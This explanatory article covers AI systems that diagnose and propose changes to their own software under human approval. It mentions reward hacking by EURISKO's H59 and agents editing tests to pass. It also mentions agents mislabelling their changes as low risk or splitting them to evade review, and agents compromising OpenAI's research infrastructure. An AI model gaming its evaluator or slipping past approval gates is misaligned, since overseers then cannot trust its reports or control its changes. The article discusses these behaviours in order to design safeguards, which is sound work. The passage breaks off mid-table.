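# Human-in-the-loop self-improvement: AI systems that diagnose and propose changes to their own software under human control

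## What it means for an AI system to help improve itself under human control

In human-in-the-loop self-improvement, an AI system helps maintain its own software under human control. The system gathers signs that something has gone wrong, looks for the cause and drafts a change. People decide whether to adopt the change and can reverse it later. Researchers built similar programs in the 1970s, but the practice matters more now because language models can read and write the kind of code built around them.

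A *model* is a trained neural network. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control code. The model and scaffold together make up a *system*. An *agent* is a system that takes many steps on its own to reach a goal.

### One repair from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs in its customers' programs. The agent edits files with a tool in its scaffold. The model supplies an old passage and a new one, and the tool finds the old passage and replaces it with the new one. For some weeks, the agent has failed on nearly every job for one customer.

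The scaffold keeps a *trace* of each job, a record of what the agent read, wrote and did. A monitoring program groups the failed jobs and flags the customer they have in common (*observe*). At the end of another failed job, the agent reports that its edits to these files seem to have no effect and gives a 70% chance that the editing tool is at fault (*report*).

An engineer then gives the agent the traces and lets it investigate in an isolated copy of the scaffold (*diagnose*). The customer's older files end each line with two invisible characters, where most files use one. The model supplies passages with only one, so the tool finds no match and changes nothing, but a bug makes it return "success" anyway. The 70% figure is only a guess until the agent reproduces the fault with a three-line test file.

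Next the agent drafts a *patch*, a proposed change to the code that a person can read, test and undo (*propose*). The patch makes the tool treat both kinds of line ending alike and return an error when it finds no match. The company runs the patched copy through its *evaluator*, the tests and scoring programs that determine whether a patch counts as an improvement (*test*). The patch fixes the failing jobs without breaking any that already passed.

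The patch now reaches an *approval gate*, which it cannot pass until an authorised person agrees. The engineer reads it (*review*) and finds that the new tool converts every line ending in any file it edits, so a one-word change would appear in the customer's records as thousands of changed lines. The tests missed this because none of them checked the lines that the agent had meant to leave alone. She sends the patch back, adds the missing test, and approves the second draft. Then she turns it on for 5% of jobs (*release*) and follows the failure rate (*watch*). On the second day, jobs start to fail on files that mix both kinds of line ending. She restores the old tool with one command (*undo*), and the new traces go back to the agent.

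That is the whole loop, and the agent did perhaps half of it. Engineers describe such divisions of labour as levels of automation, and another company might hand over more or fewer of the steps. But the engineer's approval is only an effective control if the agent can't release software without it, for instance by using a release password it holds.

The repair also left the model's weights unchanged. If the tool had returned a proper error all along and the model tended to ignore errors, the fix might have required further training. Nobody can read a change to billions of weights the way the engineer read those few lines of code, so reviewers would have had to rely almost entirely on tests, including tests as incomplete as the ones above.

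### Improving, taking part, and recursive self-improvement

Three claims about such a system sound alike and need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the system improves. A spam filter improves when engineers retrain it every night on its mistakes, but the filter does none of that work. A stronger claim is that the system takes part in its own improvement, as the coding agent did when it found the faulty tool and drafted the patch. *Recursive self-improvement* is a still stronger claim, that each improved system is also better at producing the next improvement.

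One could test the last claim directly by giving the old and new versions the same unrepaired system, the same fresh faults and the same budget, then comparing how much their patches improve the system. A higher score on customers' bugs is not enough to establish the claim. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, likewise argues that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

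The boundary of recursive self-improvement is less clear than the definitions suggest. The coding agent edits its own scaffold with the same editing tool that it repaired, so a sound repair might make it slightly better at the next one. That would be recursive in a weak sense, but what people hope for or fear is improvement that doesn't level off. Suppose the first round of repairs adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many rounds the system runs. If each round adds at least as much as the last, the total grows without limit. The ratio of each round's gain to the previous one rises as the system gets better at making repairs and falls as the easy faults run out.

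Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese explainer (the title means "How did AI learn step by step to improve itself?"), sorts the claims in much the same way, using four questions. The first is whether a change lasts beyond one answer, and the second is whether the system can run a whole cycle of changes within limits that people set. The third is whether the new version is better than the old one at producing the next change, and the fourth is whether such gains hold up on hidden tests without a loss of control. According to the explainer, systems can already do the first two, but there is not enough public evidence for the third. Wen goes slightly further, finding that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, though nobody has shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The disagreement may be about how small a gain counts.

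Company announcements blur the meaning of recursive self-improvement, partly because companies define it differently. According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, some leading AI companies apply the term to any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that month that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. This meets the loose definition but not the strict one, because people still supervise the work. The loose definition also covers a good deal of earlier work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that people have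 for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

Readers can misinterpret scores in the same way. Huxiu describes an "RSI Index" that OpenAI published with its GPT-5.6 model in July 2026, on which the new model scored 57.9% and its predecessor 41.7%. The index covers tasks such as debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments. It measures how well a model can take part in AI research, so a score of 57.9% does not mean that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has not published the full tasks or their weighting.

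### Four earlier systems and the people around them

Most of the loop's parts are decades old, and the older programs are small enough that one can see exactly what the person did.

Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, described TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a medical expert find and repair faulty rules in another program, MYCIN. MYCIN identified the likely bacteria behind an infection and recommended antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules, each with a number indicating how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion.

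In a run from December 1975, MYCIN named two bacteria for a patient. The expert rejected one of them, *Pseudomonas*, and named two others that were missing. TEIRESIAS had recorded every rule MYCIN applied, and it worked backwards from the wrong answer. It displayed Rule 184, which had produced *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's broader category was unknown. The expert accepted the rule but replied that MYCIN should have determined the category. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have supplied it, with the condition that had blocked each. The expert judged both rules correct and rightly blocked. So a rule had to be missing, and the expert now only had to work out what would let MYCIN conclude this category for this patient.

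He typed a rule in English. TEIRESIAS translated it into code and back into English, and he corrected an error in the translation. TEIRESIAS also compared the draft with existing rules on the same topic and suggested adding where the organism had entered the body, since most of those rules mentioned it. He accepted that addition and rejected another. TEIRESIAS stored the rule with its writer's name, the date and the reason for it, then reran the case. All three errors were gone, and TEIRESIAS prompted him to confirm the result before continuing.

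The loop was remarkably complete for 1975, but Davis demonstrated it on a fault he had planted by deleting an existing rule for the expert to put back. The rerun covered only the patient who had exposed the gap, which is weak evidence that a new rule does no harm to other patients. The method also assumed that the machinery applying the rules was sound and that an expert could follow it. The expert supplied all the medical knowledge, and TEIRESIAS made it easier to see which piece was missing.

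EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford in the same period, had far more freedom. It worked with *heuristics*, rules of thumb for finding new ideas in a field, and it could write new ones, including heuristics for writing heuristics. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, up to about 1,000, which rose and fell with its record. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that one early product, H59, quickly reached 999. He and his colleagues could not at first see why, but then found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

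Raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure is now called *reward hacking*. Lenat found it hard to stop because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He ended up with a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. The problem went away only by luck, because EURISKO happened to pick that heuristic as one of the first to delete.

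EURISKO also exploited loopholes to win a national naval war game tournament in 1981, and another in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and staffed them with 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. No one would design a real navy this way, but Lenat wanted to win the game as written, so here finding the loophole was an achievement. Somebody has to know what the score was for to judge whether a trick is a fault or a discovery, because the code alone doesn't show this.

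Lenat did a large share of the work himself. About every twelve hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He had also hoped EURISKO would improve its own control code, but wrote that this "has always resulted in bugs". Its successful changes to programs were in functions he had broken into small labelled pieces, each with a known purpose and format. A random change to a large block of code nearly always broke it. This is still a decent argument for making small patches to well-documented parts of a program.

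Twenty years later Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to remove the person from the loop by asking for a much higher standard of evidence. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is useful. The designer supplies axioms, formal statements that describe the hardware, the program's initial code and what is known of the environment. The designer also supplies a utility function, which defines what counts as success. A typical one is the expected sum of all future rewards:

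u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the current state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's lifetime. One part of the program acts in the world. Another part searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now yields higher u than leaving the program as it is, and makes the rewrite if it finds one.

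Leaving the program as it is includes letting the search continue, so the value of that option already accounts for every better rewrite the search might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore also proves that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the resources. People write the axioms, the utility function and the first version of the program, but nobody approves the changes after that.

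By contrast, Facebook's SapFix had a modest aim, to repair crashes in the company's Android app, and a person had to approve its patches. The Register's *Facebook can't root out fake news and hate talk* (2018) covered its announcement in September 2018. A testing tool, Sapienz, found a crash and, with a code analyser, located the code that had probably caused it. SapFix then drafted several patches. As Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* explains, it could undo the change that had introduced the bug, apply a template drawn from engineers' past fixes, or try small alterations to the crashing statement until one worked. Each patch was then tested to see whether the code compiled, whether the crash persisted, and whether new crashes appeared.

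SapFix sent the surviving patches to an engineer. It merged a patch if the engineer accepted it and dropped it if not, and it could not deploy fixes on its own. Facebook reported that engineers had accepted patches and shipped them, but gave no acceptance rate, so we know that the arrangement can work but not how often it did. SapFix repaired software other than its own, whereas the coding agent's loop applies the same arrangement to the scaffold of the agent that drafts the patches.

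### Why testing replaced proof

Like SapFix, today's self-modifying systems test their changes instead of proving that they help. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent named after Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine, evaluates its changes by benchmark scores.

The repair to the editing tool shows why. A programmer could prove a narrow claim about it, such as that the new tool never alters a line outside the passage it replaces. Proving that the patch makes the *agent* more useful would require axioms about which files customers will send and what they will want done, and a theorem about how the model will respond to the new error message. That response comes out of billions of weights that nobody knows how to reason about in this way. Schmidhuber acknowledged that any sufficiently rich formal system contains true statements it cannot prove, and that a machine with limited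 time and memory must also pass up any improvement it cannot prove within those limits. He thought this should not worry anyone, since where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". But people can do a lot without proof, such as trying the patch on two hundred jobs and checking the results.

Testing a patch on two hundred jobs covers fewer cases than a proof, which covers every case that its axioms describe. If a patch passes 200 independent tests, one can conclude at the usual 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 1.5% (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests). Even that holds only if future jobs resemble the tests, and the files with mixed line endings did not. Testing also omits the comparison between adopting the patch now and waiting. A patch that beats the current version may still be the wrong one to adopt, because it can make a better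 design harder to reach, and a before-and-after score won't reveal that.

A Gödel machine with the wrong utility function would make rewrites that provably advance the wrong goal. But the program could not bypass the proof check, because the only instructions that can add a line to a proof add valid ones, and even the proof searcher can be replaced only after a proof that the replacement is useful. A test suite is ordinary code, so an agent with write access to it can raise its score by editing the tests, much as H59 raised its worth by editing the credits. Rerunning the edited tests will not expose the trick. When testing replaces proof, the evaluator has to sit where the system cannot change it, and a person has to be responsible for what it measures.

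## Deciding what the system may change and what people must decide

Before a company switches on a loop like the coding agent's, it has to decide how much of the work the system will do and which parts of itself the system may change. These two decisions are easily confused. An agent can usually do only limited harm by rewording its own prompt, even if it does nearly all of the work, but it can do a great deal of harm by contributing a single line to its own access rules.

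### How much of the work the system does

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their internal use of AI using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. (O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks.) Anthropic labels the ratings AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The table below gives an invented example of each level for one kind of work on Epoch's list, monitoring a training run. In each example, the model's error has suddenly jumped.

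| Level | What the AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer sees the jump on a chart, finds the cause and restarts the run. |
| AL1 | Occasional convenience | She asks a chatbot what usually causes such jumps, then does all the work herself. |
| AL2 (assists) | A real speed-up on parts of the task | The AI writes a script to search the logs. She directs each step and checks everything. |
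| AL3 (collaborates) | Large chunks, under close direction | She tells the AI to examine the data from the hour before the jump. It finds a damaged file and drafts a fix, and she decides whether the file is the real cause. |
| AL4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a high-level request | She asks the AI to get the run healthy again. It traces the cause, tries a remedy on a small copy and prepares the restart. She corrects it once and approves the restart. |
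| AL5 (autonomous) | The whole task | The AI notices the jump, repairs the run and restarts it while she is asleep. |

At AL4, a person still approves the result. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, as Anthropic uses the term, the AI would find the problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved. Epoch's own wording allows "little or no" human involvement. The scale doesn't measure the quality of the approval, so a task stays at AL4 even if an engineer approves every restart without reading the request.

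Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026 and called the result its R&D Automation Index. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work", IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned levels on the scale.

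Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the August figure was the 26% mentioned earlier, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude was therefore rating work it had helped to do, and it isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower the figures. A Slack thread might show that Claude finished a job but leave out the hour an engineer spent correcting it. Engineers might also stop mentioning routine help from Claude because it no longer seems worth mentioning.

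A modest rating bias could noticeably inflate the 26% figure because 64% of the work is rated AL3, just one level below (the 90% at AL3 or above minus the 26% at AL4). If the rater wrongly promoted one in ten of the tasks that belong at AL3, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%. Wrongly demoting one in ten AL4 tasks would lower the measured share by only about 3 points. The rise since February is probably more reliable, since a modest bias can't turn 1% into 26%, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

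A separate Claude model is only a partly independent judge. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran 30 coding agents from one model family on the same 55 tasks. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks, and there was at least one that none of the 30 completed. Although these were coding failures rather than bad ratings, they are a reason to expect two Claude models to share some blind spots. A better check would be to have the engineers who did a few hundred of the tasks rate them without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside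 the company.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is compatible with the 26%, because the share of tasks that Claude leads can rise a lot without including those few. Readers can't check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

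In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used a job title instead of a level, announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still choose what to research and which results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

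Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the OpenAI agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks. If, for example, 60% of such tasks succeeded and people intervened in 55% of the successes, the agents would have completed only 27% of the tasks unaided. Like Anthropic, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, which makes both companies' figures less reliable.

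In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by a newer OpenAI figure, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. These tasks are shorter than those behind the earlier figure, so the two figures don't show a trend. The differences between kinds of work may matter more. Agents did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a finished model. A single level for the whole system would hide that difference from the people deciding what it may do.

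*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint that scientists in China posted in September 2026, classifies systems by how far they direct their own improvement. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* outlines the preprint's five levels. People lead most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system increasingly identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves its own method of improvement. A system could do AL4 work on every task in a laboratory and still rank low on this scale if people chose all the tasks.

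A high rank isn't evidence of progress either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, points out that autonomy and strength of evidence are different aspects of improvement, and a system might run its own improvement process for months without getting better. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility with no single moment of transition. Anyone running such a system therefore has reason to write down in advance which decisions stay with people, since there will be no obvious time to do it later.

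### What the system may change

A company can let an AI system change eight parts of itself: its prompts, memory, tools, control code, training data, weights, evaluator and permissions. A part needs more care if people can't predict what a change to it will do or can't undo the change.

Prompts are the easiest part to let the system change. They are ordinary text, so a person can compare the old and new versions in a minute and restore the old one with one command. But a reader can't see a change's effect from the text alone. A new instruction to "avoid unnecessary edits" looks harmless, but it might lead the agent to skip edits that some customers need, so even prompt changes have to go through tests.

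Memory consists of notes that the agent saves during one job and reads during later ones. Each note is as readable as a prompt, but an agent may write hundreds a day during ordinary work, with no release to prompt a review. The agent could also copy text from a customer's file into memory and later treat it as an instruction. Undoing a bad note requires finding the later notes that the agent based on it, which is practical only if the scaffold records which job produced each note and keeps dated copies of the whole memory.

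Tools are code, so a programmer can read and test a change to them, and restoring an old tool is easy. But restoring it does not undo what its replacement has already done. When the engineer in the earlier example restored the old editing tool, the changes the new one had made to files remained.

Control code determines which steps run, how often the agent retries and when it stops. It is harder to review than a tool, because a small change can interact with everything else. Undoing a change is simple unless it has broken the rollback mechanism, which should therefore sit outside the code the agent can edit.

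Some control code runs the improvement loop itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats lasting changes to such code as the mark of recursive self-improvement. *Dalek* (2026) describes STOP, an experiment in which a program for improving code worked on its own code. Average performance rose from round to round when the program used GPT-4 and fell when it used weaker models. A poor change to the code that runs the loop can spoil every later change, while a poor change to a tool spoils the jobs that use it. Even short changes to the loop's code therefore deserve close scrutiny.

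Training data is hard to review because there is too much to read. If 200 of 200,000 examples are bad and a reviewer reads 300 at random, she has only about a 26% chance of seeing even one bad example. Bad examples are easy to remove before training. After training, deleting them from the data doesn't undo what the model learned from them, and the dependable remedy is to return to an earlier version of the model and train again.

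Weights are the hardest part of the system to inspect, but changes to them are among the easiest to undo if the company has kept the old file. If engineers have since adjusted prompts and tools to suit the new model, they have to restore those too.

The evaluator and permissions are often short and easy to read, but reversing a change to them doesn't undo its effects. If someone loosens a test in March and a colleague notices in June, restoring the test takes a minute, but every patch the company accepted in between needs testing again. Permissions determine which files, networks and passwords the agent can reach. An engineer can revoke access to a customer database in seconds but can't retrieve data the agent has already sent elsewhere.

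Another reason for companies to keep these two parts out of the system's reach is that every other control depends on them. A program can inflate its own score without any intent to deceive, as H59 did in EURISKO. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes AIDE², which has a safer arrangement. An outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent, and only changes that hold up on held-out tests are kept.

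A line in a settings file is not enough to keep a system from changing its own permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The access an agent can obtain may differ from the access a company thinks it has granted, so someone has to test what the agent can actually reach.

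An agent can still report a bad test and even draft a correction, as long as it can't install the correction itself. Tests contain bugs, and an agent that runs them all day is well placed to notice them. People should review the correction separately from any patch that it would help pass. Otherwise, the reviewer has to judge the patch and the standard for judging it at the same time.

### Whether audits should follow the scaffold

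Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues at the software company OnCorps argue that a coding agent may have changed significantly since its last assessment even if the company hasn't retrained the model. An auditor might reasonably assume otherwise, because safety rules for AI often focus on the model.

Their argument starts from an agent that repeatedly revises a piece of work. Let V₀ be the quality score of its first draft, B the highest score it can reach, and η the average gain from each round. Then

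η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B − V₀

for any number of rounds T. If the first draft scores 0.4 and the agent can't get past 0.9, the gains add up to at most 0.5, so no more than ten rounds can each add 0.05. As long as B stays fixed, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. They can stay above some fixed amount indefinitely only if B keeps rising.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then make the contentious assumption that an agent can raise B by rewriting its scaffold, without any change to its weights. For example, an agent might write a script to test one piece of code in isolation, then reuse it in later rounds to check patches that it couldn't check before. They also assume that the weights set a limit that no scaffold can overcome. If both assumptions hold, a system with a frozen model will eventually level off, but it may become much more capable first. An auditor who returns only after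 the model is retrained would miss that increase in capability.

The inequality is correct and, as the paper acknowledges, elementary. The result depends mainly on its assumptions, and nobody has measured the final limit for any real model. That limit could be well above the level at which people would start to worry, in which case a guarantee that it exists offers little reassurance.

The paper's data are inconclusive. In 1,650 runs on 55 real software bugs, the gain from each extra round of revision shrank towards zero, but the remaining bugs were also fewer and harder. In 401 real development sessions with AI, successive saved versions changed less and less code. The same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may be typical of software work in general.

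Other evidence is mixed. STOP's gains with GPT-4 came from changes to the code around a fixed model, which supports the idea that scaffolds matter. But *Dalek* cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which automatic scaffold rewriting didn't consistently beat giving the model more computation per task, when both had the same feedback and budget. The gains from rewriting also carried over poorly to held-out tests.

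The deciding experiment would hold the model fixed, add scaffold capabilities one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If new capabilities let the agent solve tasks it could not solve before, however many times it tried, that would be real support for the hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specify this experiment but have not run it.

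Their practical advice seems right anyway, for the simpler reason that scaffold changes can change the risks whether or not they improve any benchmark score. A new tool can give an agent internet access, and new control code can let it run for a week or start fifty copies of itself. An auditor should therefore return when a scaffold change adds access, running time, copies or the power to alter the improvement loop. Returning for every reworded prompt would produce mostly false alarms.

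### Approval for every change or approval by risk

The strictest position requires a person to approve every change a system makes to itself. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, took roughly this view in a statement from Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The proposal also covered creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

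Under this wording, the system must not be *able* to improve itself without approval, so an instruction it could ignore would not be enough. People must also assist, which appears to rule out AL5 for this kind of work even where someone has approved the project. The statement sets no minimum size for an improvement, so read literally, it would require the coding agent to get approval before saving a note about a customer's line endings.

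There is a decent case for requiring a named person to approve every change. A rule without exceptions is easy to enforce, because any change without a named approver is a violation. Nobody has to decide which changes are minor, so nobody can misjudge them. The rule also catches the gradual buildup of changes, where fifty harmless ones add up to a system that no one on the staff understands any more.

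Human reviewers have limited attention. If an agent proposes 400 changes a week and a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing them all takes 200 hours, or five full-time engineers. A company with one reviewer can give each change only six minutes, whether it grants a new network permission or adds a comma to a prompt. If tests and random spot checks handle 360 minor changes, the reviewer can spend nearly an hour on each of the other 40. Large operations have already had to ration human attention in this way. Mint reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and pass about 50 to people.

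An agent that grades the risk of its own changes could avoid human approval by labeling them "low risk." A program outside the agent's control should therefore assign the grade, using facts it can check, such as which files the change touches, whether it adds access and how many customers it affects. Any change the program can't classify should go to a person. The company also needs to limit how many minor changes can build up before someone reviews their combined effect. Otherwise, an agent could make a large change in small pieces without approval.

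Even careful people will disagree about some of the lines. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On balance, grading by risk is the better policy for prompts, memory and ordinary tools, where tests catch many problems and mistakes are mostly reversible. For weights, the evaluator, permissions and the improvement loop itself, the strict rule adds little work, because such changes should be rare. Describing this mixture as approval for everything, because a person approves the rule that lets minor changes through, probably stretches the word "explicit" further than the Beijing signatories intended.

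The table applies this policy to six changes that the coding agent from the earlier example might propose. For each change, the agent lacks the access to put it into effect without the named approver.

| Proposed change | What determines the risk | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Save a note that one customer's files use two-character line endings | The note affects one customer, and the scaffold deletes it after 30 days | A program outside the agent's control, under a rule that an engineer has approved. She reads a sample of notes each week |
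| Add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to reread a file after a failed edit | It reaches every customer, but it is readable and quick to undo | The same program, if all tests pass. An engineer reads the week's prompt changes together |
| Repair the editing tool | The tool alters customers' files, and restoring the old version won't repair them | An engineer who has read the patch and the test results |
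| Delete a test that the agent reports as faulty | It changes what counts as success for every later patch | The person responsible for the evaluator, who has no stake in the patches that fail the test. She also retests recent patches |
| Let the agent download software from the internet | It opens a route for hostile code to enter and for customers' data to leave | The head of security, for a named list of sites and a fixed period |
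| Train the model further on 50,000 of the agent's own successful jobs | Nobody can read the result, and some of the "successes" may be wrong | The executive responsible for model releases, after a separate team has run held-out tests |

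## Getting the system to say how sure it is

Reviewers can't read every patch with the same care, so it helps to know which ones are likely to fail. In the editing-tool repair, the agent gave a 70% chance that the tool was at fault, but the engineer couldn't tell how reliable that figure was. She could find out by collecting a few hundred such statements and checking how often they were right. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches that record. A well-calibrated agent is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence.

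### Where an estimate can come from

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. It has to be asked because models rarely volunteer their doubts where a reader needs them. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one, so hedges carry some information. But 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and a reviewer who checked only the hedged answers would have missed them.

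As it writes, a language model computes a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. A program can average the probabilities of the tokens in a patch to give the whole patch a score. But the score reflects how predictable the text was, and very predictable code can still do the wrong thing.

A company can also run the same job several times and see how often the results agree. If seven of eight attempts attribute the failure to the editing tool, the diagnosis is more credible than if three do. Patches are harder to compare because two correct ones may have no lines in common. A program has to run them and compare what they do. Attempts by the same model can also agree because they all make the same mistake.

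The remaining option is to train a separate predictor on past jobs whose outcomes the company knows. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes one that uses features of the whole trace, such as the number of steps and how much the token probabilities fluctuate within a step. A much simpler predictor is *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve to past outcomes and uses it to correct each new confidence score. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models on program repair and similar tasks, and found that finer-grained scores were better calibrated than one score for the whole output. This may be because a single bad edit can ruin an otherwise good patch.

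| Method | Extra cost | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | One line of text, or more if the agent inspects the patch first | Before, during or after a job, with any model |
| Token probabilities | Almost nothing | As the model writes, if its provider reveals them |
| Agreement among attempts | Eight attempts cost about eight times as much as one | After all the attempts have finished |
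| Trained predictor | A stock of past jobs with known outcomes, then little per job | Once that stock exists, and again after each major change to the system |

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three methods on five models that searched the web to answer difficult questions. It scored each method by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The percentage that a model stated at its last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat every token-probability score on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Eight repeated attempts, tested with two of the models, did better only on a set of expert exam questions. Asking the model for a percentage also costs the least, so it is a sensible place to start.

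### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose the coding agent rates 100 patches before anyone tests them.

| Stated chance of working | Patches | Worked | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

The *calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of patches in each group:

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12

If the agent uses many different percentages, an analyst first sorts them into ranges, often ten of equal width.

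The *Brier score* looks at patches one at a time. It counts an outcome as 1 if the patch works and 0 if it fails, and averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

[42 × (0.9 − 1)² + 18 × (0.9 − 0)² + 24 × (0.6 − 1)² + 16 × (0.6 − 0)²] ÷ 100 = 0.246

Lower is better for both measures. The 18 patches that failed after a rating of 90% contribute more than half of the Brier score, because squaring the errors gives confident mistakes much more weight.

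Neither number is enough to tell whether the ratings are useful. An agent that gave every patch 66%, the overall success rate, would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.224. It would beat the coding agent on both measures but give the engineer no help in choosing which patches to read. Correcting the coding agent's 90% ratings to 70% also brings its calibration error to zero, but it lowers the Brier score only to 0.222, because ratings of 70% and 60% hardly separate good patches from bad. The AUROC stays at about 0.55, because the correction doesn't make the agent any better at telling which patches will fail.

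### Predictions before, during and after a task

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. Predicting whether dozens of file edits and test runs will end in a working patch is harder.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt it could read the code but not run it, during the attempt it saw the trace so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

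| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted three-quarters through | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

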